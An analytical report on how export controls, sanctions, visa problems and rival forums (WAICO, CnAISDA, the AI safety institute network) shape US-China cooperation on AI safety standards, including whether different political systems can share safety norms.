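The engineer with the new stop test could now present it to a committee that included Huawei, provided her method was low-level technology and the committee intended to publish the standard. The Linux Foundation suggests that participants record this intention, for example in the minutes. The exemption depends on the activity, not the type of organisation, so it can apply in SC 42, the IEEE or a new body.

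Most of the SC 42 documents on AI safety deal with management, risk assessment and controllability, which can usually be discussed without sharing controlled technology. The exemption should therefore cover most of the committee's work. It is less useful for joint research on dangerous capabilities. If an American and a Chinese laboratory wanted to compare confidential tests of whether a model can help design a weapon, they might not be working towards a standard, and export controls could apply to some of the details. They would then need a licence or another exemption, such as the one for research meant for publication.

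This matters more now that the Entity List includes organisations active in AI safety. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, which signed the Seoul safety commitments, in January 2025. In March 2025 it added BAAI, which led the release of the Beijing AI Principles. Their staff can still sign public statements and discuss published research with Americans, but Americans need legal advice before doing private technical work with them.

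In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations, then suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, many unlisted subsidiaries will face the same controls as their parent companies. Standards work that meets the three conditions would remain exempt.

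### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

The next public dispute concerned sanctions, a separate body of law that the US Treasury administers. Export controls restrict the release of goods and technology, while sanctions can also prohibit services to particular people and organisations. NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, belongs to an American foundation that treats peer review, editing and publishing as services.

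On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that barred submissions from sanctioned institutions and linked to a US Treasury search tool. The tool covers several lists with very different consequences. The list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) bans Americans from almost all dealings with the people and organisations on it. Other lists are much narrower. The one Huawei had been on since 2021, for example, restricts American investment in its securities but does not restrict peer review of its papers.

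The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March. Its statement, reproduced in Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026), accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange. The federation called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to the conference and stop reviewing or doing other work for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if the organisers did not correct the policy.

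Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. Its *Statement* (2026) redirected the money to Chinese conferences or to international ones that respected Chinese scholars. Researchers could no longer cite papers from the conference as representative achievements when applying for CAST projects. CAST would still recognise a paper's academic influence if a Chinese society had evaluated it fairly.

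NeurIPS apologised later the same day, according to Baptista, a Reuters journalist. On NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page (2026), the organisers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and wrote that they had never intended to go beyond their legal obligations. The corrected policy, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and people or institutions affiliated with them. The policy also mistakenly places the sanctions office, which is part of the Treasury, in the State Department.

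Some researchers outside China objected too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore refused to review papers for the conference. She welcomed the correction but still disliked American control over academic publishing. Others wanted the foundation to leave the United States. Yasser Roudi of King's College London thought the organisers should at least have told researchers whether they had asked the Treasury for exemptions.

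The IEEE in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2026 had similar reasons to exclude more people than the law required. An organisation may be prosecuted for admitting someone the law excludes, but if it wrongly excludes someone, it can apologise and change its policy. The Chinese societies made wrongful exclusion riskier by threatening a boycott. NeurIPS corrected its policy within four days, before the episode could do much damage to the conference, though it is difficult to separate the effect of the societies' pressure from that of legal advice.

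CAST's sanctions had no end date and did not depend on a change of policy, unlike the China Computer Federation's threat. They mainly affected Chinese researchers, who could lose travel money and credit for their work. Even so, Chinese participation continued, and the 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes Liu Tieyan as the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China.

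### Visas and pressure on universities

A researcher whose paper is accepted may still be unable to attend. Chinese authors submitted the most papers to IJCAI 2026, another large AI conference, but visa problems prevented many from attending, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). The conference was in Bremen, Germany, so moving events out of the United States does not always solve the problem. The China Computer Federation had already lowered IJCAI's ranking, but that did not reduce Chinese submissions. The federation's threat to delist NeurIPS might therefore have had less effect on researchers than its wording suggested.

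NeurIPS is holding its 2026 meeting across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, which may help some authors who cannot get an American visa, although Australia and France have their own entry rules. For standards committees, joining by video is only a partial substitute for attending in person, because people also make deals outside the meetings.

American universities that depend on defence money also have a reason to avoid Chinese partners, even where the law allows joint work. The US Defense Department keeps a list of foreign institutions it considers a security concern, known as the 1286 list, and many of them are Chinese. In October 2026 it announced that certain American universities had "fully mitigated" their relationships with institutions on the list. China's commerce ministry replied that the policy forced American institutions to take sides and damaged normal cooperation, according to Xinhua's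 *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). The ministry did not identify any AI safety project that had ended as a result.

### Measures aimed at influence

Export controls and sanctions affect standards work mostly as a side effect. Two other policies deal directly with who shapes international rules.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It says that many international efforts on AI have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence.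 The plan does not call for expelling Chinese members. To carry it out, American officials and companies would have to attend the same meetings as those members, which is also the aim of the export exemption.

The European Union went further by changing who may vote. Regulation 2022/2480, adopted in December 2022, applies to the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. When the European Commission asks them for a standard, only the national standards bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries may take the main decisions, including whether to accept the request, start a project or adopt the finished text.

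The EU rule that only national bodies can vote on standards requested by the European Commission had the most effect in ETSI, the telecoms standards body, where member companies could previously vote on them. The rule does not mention China, and it removes American companies' votes as well as Huawei's. It had little effect on the standards for the EU's AI Act, because the Commission requested those from CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already held the votes. Foreign companies can still supply experts and argue for their wording during drafting.

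### Security or an empty chair?

Supporters of limits have a good argument about confidential technology. If the US government has evidence that a company threatens national security, it makes little sense to let American engineers teach that company advanced methods just because they are in a standards meeting. The current exemption addresses this concern by leaving most sensitive technology under export controls.

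The EU's voting rule has a different justification. Officially recognised European standards carry legal weight, so the people who approve them have some of the power of legislators. It is reasonable to reserve that power for bodies that answer to European countries. A similar rule would be harder to justify in SC 42, whose standards are meant for worldwide use and where China already has only one vote.

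Chinese state influence is a weaker argument for excluding Chinese engineers, because there is little evidence that the state has changed the content of AI safety standards. Excluding them also does not fix a draft that lacks input from civil society.

BIS itself made the best case against broad limits in 2024, when it concluded that the security threat from giving up American participation "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology. If Americans leave a committee, the listed companies remain and write the standard without them, and American companies may then have to redesign their products to meet it. One commenter raised a concern closer to AI safety, that a listed company shut out of a standards body might find a security flaw and not report it.

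Sanctions and export controls have also reduced trust. Chinese societies could cite both the 2019 and 2026 disputes as evidence that access to international science depends on American policy. Weeks after the NeurIPS dispute, 16 societies affiliated with CAST launched an initiative on AI governance and condemned "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'", according to CoinGeek (2026). The dispute gave the organisers a recent example to use, though the timing does not prove that it caused the initiative.

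For most work on AI safety standards, the case for open technical discussion is stronger than the case for restricting it. A committee deciding how to test an emergency stop gains little security by excluding a Chinese engineer, and it may lose someone who knows how the test could fail. Restrictions are easier to justify for details that would help someone build a weapon. Limiting discussion of those details would protect security better than a rule based only on who employs the participants.

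## Do different political systems rule out shared safety norms?

Differences between political systems do not rule out shared safety norms, but they limit what such norms can usefully cover. Chinese and Western inspectors can apply the same rule about machines that fail to stop, even if they want the rule for different reasons. On political content and state surveillance, how people apply a rule depends on their reason for having it, so shared wording can hide a disagreement. Mistrust is a separate obstacle that would remain even if both sides had the same values.

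### The sceptical argument

The case against shared norms has four steps:

1. A safety norm protects something people value, so it depends on a judgement about what counts as harm.
2. China's government and liberal democracies judge some harms differently, especially where individual rights conflict with the authority of the state.
3. Officials on each side will therefore read the same agreed words in their own way.
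4. A government can then cite the agreement to defend practices that the other side rejects, such as censorship or the tracking of a minority.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is similarly sceptical about the safety commitments that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Singer saw the commitments as a sign that Chinese and Western companies were converging, but the China Media Project calls them an example of "imagined convergence". It also urges caution about Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's claim that China cares about the same safety risks.

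### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In AI policy, it can refer to extreme risks from advanced AI, to a model's cybersecurity, or to "content security", which includes controls on politically sensitive material (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). Some analysts write "safety/security" when they can't tell which is meant.

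Translators often have to choose between "safety" and "security". The Chinese drafters of GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for generative AI services, called it "Basic security requirements" in English. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), uses "safety" because its translators thought the standard dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate sabotage. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* uses both words together.

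Context can often settle what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noticed that the clause was in a part of the document on public security, after passages on food and drug safety and biosecurity, and that a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety. Official commentaries were less consistent. One mentioned employment and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily* dealt more directly with the risks of large models.

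English has separate words for "safety" and "security", but English-speaking governments' usage also shifts. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* warned that the change might reflect a dangerous narrowing of focus.

### Controllable by whom?

For years, senior Chinese leaders called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they were mainly concerned with national security and sovereign control over the technology. A system built entirely with Chinese parts could be controllable in this sense even if its operators had no reliable way to stop it.

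More recent statements are closer to the engineering meaning used in TS 8200. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative and demanded that AI always remain under human control, a phrase from the 2021 Ethical Norms. When TC260 added loss of control to its safety framework in 2025, the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing wrote, according to China Daily, that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival.

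Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum on the conference, still found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its designers intended. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

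"Human control" also leaves open which humans are in control. An engineer, a court and a police ministry would all qualify.

### A Chinese standard that joins politics and technical faults

GB/T 45654-2025 gives the sceptics their best evidence. An appendix lists 31 safety risks in five groups, covering both training data and what a model produces:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
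| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy |
| Needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or automatic control |

Much of the list would be familiar to regulators elsewhere. In its translation of a 2024 predecessor, CSET described risks such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement as widely recognised internationally. But it described the rules for questions about Chinese politics and history as specific to China's censored internet.

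The political items also count heavily in the tests. The standard's suggested method uses at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. This requires at least 400 questions on core values, compared with at least 40 on inaccurate or useless answers. A model could not pass just by refusing political questions, because a separate set of at least 500 questions that it should not refuse includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

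For a model to comply, at least 90% of its sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. If a developer reported a score of 92%, a foreign regulator could not tell whether the failures were calls for rebellion, insults to women or bad medical advice, and so would learn little about technical safety. But because the questions are sorted by risk, the developer could publish separate results for each group, and other countries could use the ones they cared about.

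The 31 risks do not include helping to design weapons or escaping human control, although TC260's voluntary framework covers both. A related draft standard on training data goes further on politics and defines safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, according to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. If an international standard required developers to remove "unsafe content" from training data without defining the term, a Chinese regulator could cite it to support censorship.

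### Privacy from companies and from the state

Chinese rules can be quite strict about protecting privacy from companies. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a developer needs people's consent before training on their personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. Users must also have a convenient way to stop a service from training on what they type, such as one that takes no more than four clicks. The 2018 white paper on AI standards, which DigiChina translated in part, argued that consent alone was not enough, because AI can work out private facts from public data, or learn about one person from a friend's data.

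These rules bind service providers but do not limit what the police may collect. In November 2019 the Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that failed to meet privacy standards, which shows that China enforces some privacy rules. But that ministry also runs the police, so its enforcement offers little protection against police surveillance.

Some Western critics want censorship and surveillance treated as AI safety problems. An article in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls for human-rights checks on companies that sell tools for analysing and managing public opinion. It warns that companies in open societies could do the same if governments leave the matter to the market. A safety norm based on this view would have little chance of Chinese support.

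### The reply: agree on the rule, not the reason

The main reply is *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020). One of its five co-authors, Yi Zeng, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. The paper draws on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, and makes two arguments.

"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" argues that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding, as compared with basic disagreement, undermines trust. Many Western accounts describe China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen. When the paper was written, the system was a collection of separate schemes. Most scores came from financial institutions, and many of the measures dealt with problems such as fraud and corruption in local government.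 Chinese scholars at a workshop said that people in China also misunderstand the West, often treating the United States as typical and overlooking how much it differs from Europe on privacy.

Second, people can agree on a practical rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". The philosopher John Rawls described a related idea, the "overlapping consensus", in which groups support the same norm for different reasons. For example, Buddhist and Western thinkers can both support human rights, though they have very different views of the individual's place in the universe.

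One objection is that the resulting norms may be too "thin" to require much of anyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is stronger when several traditions each provide substantial reasons to support it. They agree it would be worrying if one culture used practical arguments to force its values on others, or if the parties had hardly any moral reasons for agreeing.

They show that misunderstandings exist but do not measure how much harm these cause compared with real disagreements. They also accept that deep disagreements will remain, including over the relationship between the individual, society and the state. One of their examples, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, only partly supports their case, because countries with very different traditions have joined it but no nuclear-armed state has. A better example comes from the Cold War, when the United States shared technology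 for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, a rival with an opposed political system.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground more systematically. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled each relevant passage with the risk or governance method it discussed. This produced 241 Chinese and 189 American quotations.

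Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each topic and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They rated it "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting different groups |
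| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, registration, watermarking, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on inputs such as data or computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

The results only roughly fit the idea that technical norms are easier to share. The overlap on risk assessment was weak, even though the topic sounds technical. The strong overlap on consultation hides a political difference. The American documents call for involving civil society and local communities, while the evidence of actual consultation in China consists mainly of standards written by academics, companies and government bodies.

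The two sets of documents are also not equivalent, since about 85% of the American quotations came from the executive branch, whereas 48% of the Chinese ones came from companies. On some topics, the study therefore compares the White House with Alibaba or Tencent. The weak result for privacy may be partly because the researchers left out China's general law on personal information. They also did not use a statistical measure of agreement between the people labelling the passages.

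The study's biggest limitation is its age. Much of its American material comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety and has an interest in finding topics for discussion. The study lists useful places to start, but it can't show what either government would accept today.

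Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss dangerous capabilities directly, and that bodies such as ISO work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing for commercial products.

### When the reason changes the rule

A shared norm is most likely to work when inspectors from both countries would agree on what counts as a failure. They would probably both call it a failure if a machine kept running after someone pressed the stop button, or if a thief copied a company's model, but they would not agree about a chatbot that criticises a government.

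Tests for help with chemical weapons fall in between. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a CAICT safety benchmark initially listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in a subcategory with gambling and pornography. A tester using that approach would probably count forbidden answers. Biden's order instead concerned how much AI adds to what someone could already do with the internet.

The two tests can give opposite results. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from a textbook might fail the first test but pass the second, because the fact is easy to find anyway. If a model corrects a chemist's mistakes, it might pass the first test because no single answer is forbidden, but fail the second. This disagreement has little to do with individual rights, and the two sides could resolve it by running both tests.

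Shared norms on bias are harder to set. Documents from both countries contain objections to discrimination by ethnicity, sex and religion, but the Chinese company Baichuan acknowledged that its models might not fully account for biases that matter outside China. An international standard could require a bias test and let each country choose the questions, but a certificate would then mean something different in each country.

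### Human oversight of a boiler and of police cameras

An international standard requiring that a qualified person be able to see what an AI system is doing, overrule it and stop it could easily apply to very different systems. One clause of GB/T 45654-2025 lists automatic control and public security together as important uses that need protection suited to the risk, although the standard covers only generative AI services for the public.

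The first system controls the fuel supply to a factory boiler. One inspector cares about the workers' right to a safe workplace, and another about the state's duty to prevent disasters. Both would simulate a dangerous rise in pressure, then check that the operator sees a warning and can cut the fuel before the boiler reaches its pressure limit. If the fuel stopped too late, both would fail the system.

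The second system compares faces on street cameras with a police watchlist and alerts officers to a match. Here the inspectors might interpret the same rule differently:

| Question | Oversight to protect individuals | Oversight to keep the authorities in command |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the system? | A court or regulator outside the police | The officer on duty and senior police |
| What do they check? | Whether the match is right and the person should be on the list | Whether the match is right |
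| Who can order a stop? | A court, after a complaint | The police |
| What is a failure? | Tracking a peaceful protester | Missing someone on the list |

The fourth step of the sceptical argument is a case in which the police use the network to follow peaceful protesters, and a trained officer approves every alert. The first inspector would fail the system because it does the kind of harm that oversight is supposed to prevent. The second would pass it because a qualified person can see, overrule and stop the system, which meets the written requirement. The government could then point to an international certificate when critics complained.

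The drafters could require an overseer outside the police and a way for people to complain. That would make the disagreement explicit, and China might refuse to sign. Or they could limit the standard to industrial equipment and state that compliance does not imply approval of a system's purpose. The second option protects fewer people, but it would be much easier to agree on and harder to use as an excuse for abuse.

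### Disagreements within countries and between allies

The second reading of oversight is not exclusively Chinese, since a police force in a democracy might prefer it too. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues list American uses of AI in immigration control and criminal justice among the contentious cases.

American policy on safety has also changed sharply. President Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. After President Trump withdrew it, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Siddiqui et al.).

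Chinese experts also disagree among themselves. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Wen Gao of Peking University described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Lab wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Government priorities change too. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a pattern in which the government promotes growth when it considers China technologically weak and tightens control when it considers China strong.

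Which countries agree on privacy depends on the issue. A European official might find China's consent rules for companies more familiar than American practice, but would probably side with the Americans on police surveillance.

Countries make laws despite these disagreements, which weakens the claim that differing values make common rules impossible. But a country has courts to decide what a disputed law means, while no court can do that for an AI safety norm between the United States and China.

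### Obstacles that shared values would not remove

Even if American and Chinese officials had identical values and agreed that developers must test every model for dangerous capabilities before using it, they would still have trouble checking compliance. Foreign researchers can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, and can test many American models through paid access. These tests show what a released model does, but not whether the developer tested it beforehand or what the developer's unreleased models can do. Inspectors would need records or access inside the laboratory to find out.

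Disclosure creates another problem, because proof that a developer has tested a model may also reveal how capable the model is and how the tests work. RAND, an American research institute, raised this problem in the title of its commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025). In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan suggests sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it.

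Finally, each side may fear that the other will cheat. Suppose a country gains a lead worth three points if it skips the tests undetected, but loses six points if it is caught. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, its average gain from cheating is 3(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 3 − 9*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below one in three. Better inspection raises *p*, and a larger penalty lowers the *p* needed to deter cheating, and neither requires the two countries to agree about free speech.

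Suspicion about motives makes this worse. A column reprinted in Jewish World Review argues that Chinese officials already accept that the risks are serious but need persuading "that AI safety is not another name for holding China back". American export controls on chips give them a reason to suspect that it is.

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, so each country should improve safety for its own reasons and exchange information on threats and tests. He does not expect the two sides to trust each other, but he thinks long technical discussions reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This evidence is useful but limited, because a country's officials may understand a risk well while its companies skip the tests. Sheehan accepts that the approach guarantees nothing and may not be enough.

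*China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) also argues that technical cooperation does not require shared laws, and lists incident reporting as one possible form of cooperation. In September 2026, the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

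The two governments could also interpret the channel's terms differently. Before the summit, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposal to report AI incidents that threaten national security. GB/T 45654-2025 puts endangering national security and harming the national image under the same item in its list of risks. An American official might expect an alert about an AI agent attacking a power grid, while a Chinese official might also expect one about a chatbot spreading political rumours. The two governments could avoid this by listing the events that require an alert, such as an AI system breaking into critical infrastructure or operating outside its developer's control.

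## Are China and the West building separate forums?

China and the West are building separate forums for political cooperation on AI and for testing advanced models, but so far not for writing technical standards. China has founded an intergovernmental organisation that no major Western democracy has joined, and the main network of AI safety institutes began without China. Neither body has taken over standards work from ISO/IEC or the IEEE. Both sides still belong to SC 42 and the United Nations, and in 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a new dialogue on AI.

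### From an initiative to an organisation

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. China (2025) submitted the text of the initiative to a UN commission on science and technology. In it, China calls on countries to give equal weight to development and security and to build consensus through dialogue. China also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and supports discussions within the UN framework on creating an international institution for AI.

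Premier Li Qiang announced a 13-point Action Plan on 26 July 2025 that relies on existing standards bodies. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the plan supports dialogue between national standards bodies and the use of ISO, IEC and the ITU. It calls for faster work on standards for security, industrial uses and ethics, and for a unified system of computing power standards. ANSI's summary does not mention the IEEE, where Chinese companies have led several AI standards.

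On the same day, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Central European institute CEIAS, describes them as countries of the Global South, although they include Russia and Serbia.

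WAICO's membership has grown since then. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. On 6 November, China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement, making China the first country to do so, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so it was still two short.

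WAICO is independent of the UN, unlike the institution that Xi's initiative had envisaged. However, the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

### What can WAICO do about standards and safety?

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. One of its four purposes is to address AI risks collectively while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. Its functions include helping members build AI capabilities, encouraging open-source development, and aligning members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

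The wording on standards is ambiguous. Members could align their standards by adopting the same ISO/IEC documents, adopting Chinese ones, or writing their own. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, describes the function as "harmonizing technical standards", which sounds slightly stronger.

None of the functions that Magliveras lists for WAICO involves testing models, inspecting developers or certifying products, so it has a mandate to discuss safety but no stated means of checking it. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still issue binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. That is possible, but WAICO has yet to start work and would need to be much more ambitious.

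WAICO's Council decides by consensus where it can. If it can't, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, as long as two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 must attend. If only those 26 vote, 18 of them can take a decision for the whole organisation, which is fewer than half the members. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with the original 29 members, but two thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14.)

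If WAICO starts with only three members, two would form a quorum, so China and one partner could set the budget and the first programme of work. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. Later members could change those decisions only by winning a vote.

The agreement also lets companies, individuals and outside governments contribute money if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. A Chinese AI company could therefore help pay for a programme that trains foreign officials in the company's methods. A Western company could do the same, though its government might object.

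### Smaller forums with mixed membership

Some Chinese-linked forums include Western participants. In 2024, the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental body in Geneva, published security tests for language models that Chinese and American companies had worked on together. Companies can use these tests without waiting for national standards bodies to vote, but the WDTA's documents lack the status that trade rules give to international standards, so regulators have less reason to adopt them.

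The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, has a programme on AI standards. Contributors to its November 2025 report on global AI standards included two people from the ITU, staff of Nokia's Chinese joint venture and the German testing company TÜV SÜD, and an expert from the EU-funded project that follows Chinese standards work. A CAICT official and John Higgins of an international AI governance association led the work. Most of the other contributors came from Chinese companies.

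Sixteen Chinese scientific societies launched an AI governance initiative in 2026, soon after the NeurIPS dispute. The initiative has a narrower base. It gives Chinese scientists a common voice, but it cannot set standards.

### The safety institutes and China's counterpart

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study and try to reduce the risks of AI. The British and American ones test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

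China was not a founding member, but the network has always included non-Western countries. Countries can also join both Chinese-led and Western-led groups. Kenya, for example, belongs to the network and has signed the WAICO agreement.

China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account and draws on interviews with dozens of people. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing bodies. In its Chinese name, CnAISDA is a "research network", and "development" comes before "safety".

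CnAISDA's leaders are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. All three have signed joint statements on extreme risks with Western scientists. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible, although CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

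The membership of the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is under the industry ministry, is harder to explain. The center coordinates industry associations and does work for the military industry, but has little connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to advocate for development.

In June 2025 CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. It did not test models itself, although CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory did. It has therefore given foreign institutes a Chinese contact, but one without the same powers as theirs. Contact with the American institute is also difficult because BAAI's place on the Entity List complicates private technical work.

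A year later, China's safety institutions looked stronger. Paul Triolo describes a network of specialised bodies in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for evaluating models, while groups in Beijing work on defining risks. CnAISDA, CAICT and the standards committee TC260 took part in the same workshops and dialogues.

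Triolo also identifies a conflict of interest, because the Shanghai laboratory develops its own advanced models and would be judging competitors. There is also little public evidence that it can demand access to their models before release. Alvin Wang Graylin, in the same collection, is less impressed by the change. His contacts told him that regulators still understand safety mainly as security and control of information, and that Chinese laboratories give little priority to the risk of losing control of AI systems. Both accounts may be accurate, since Triolo was mostly describing specialist institutes, while Graylin was mostly describing regulators and companies.

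### Where both sides still meet

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The signers recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to cooperate on the risks. The declaration set no limits and created no body to carry it out. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined, so the later summits did not simply divide China from the West.

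Singer and colleagues conclude that including senior Chinese figures at Bletchley, and in other international work, helped to make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. The experts behind CnAISDA then built it so that China could keep taking part in international discussions of AI safety. A meeting that included China therefore contributed to the creation of a separate Chinese institution.

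The UN has two newer channels, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly adopted the rules for both in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Both deal only with non-military AI, a limit that appeared in an earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025).

The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before WAICO's signing. According to Graylin and colleagues, it drew over 1,500 submissions. Safety was the top concern for most of the groups outside government, whereas governments cared most about developing AI capabilities at home. WAICO's programme therefore fits what many governments want better than a treaty on dangerous models would. Magliveras does not expect either UN channel to produce binding law.

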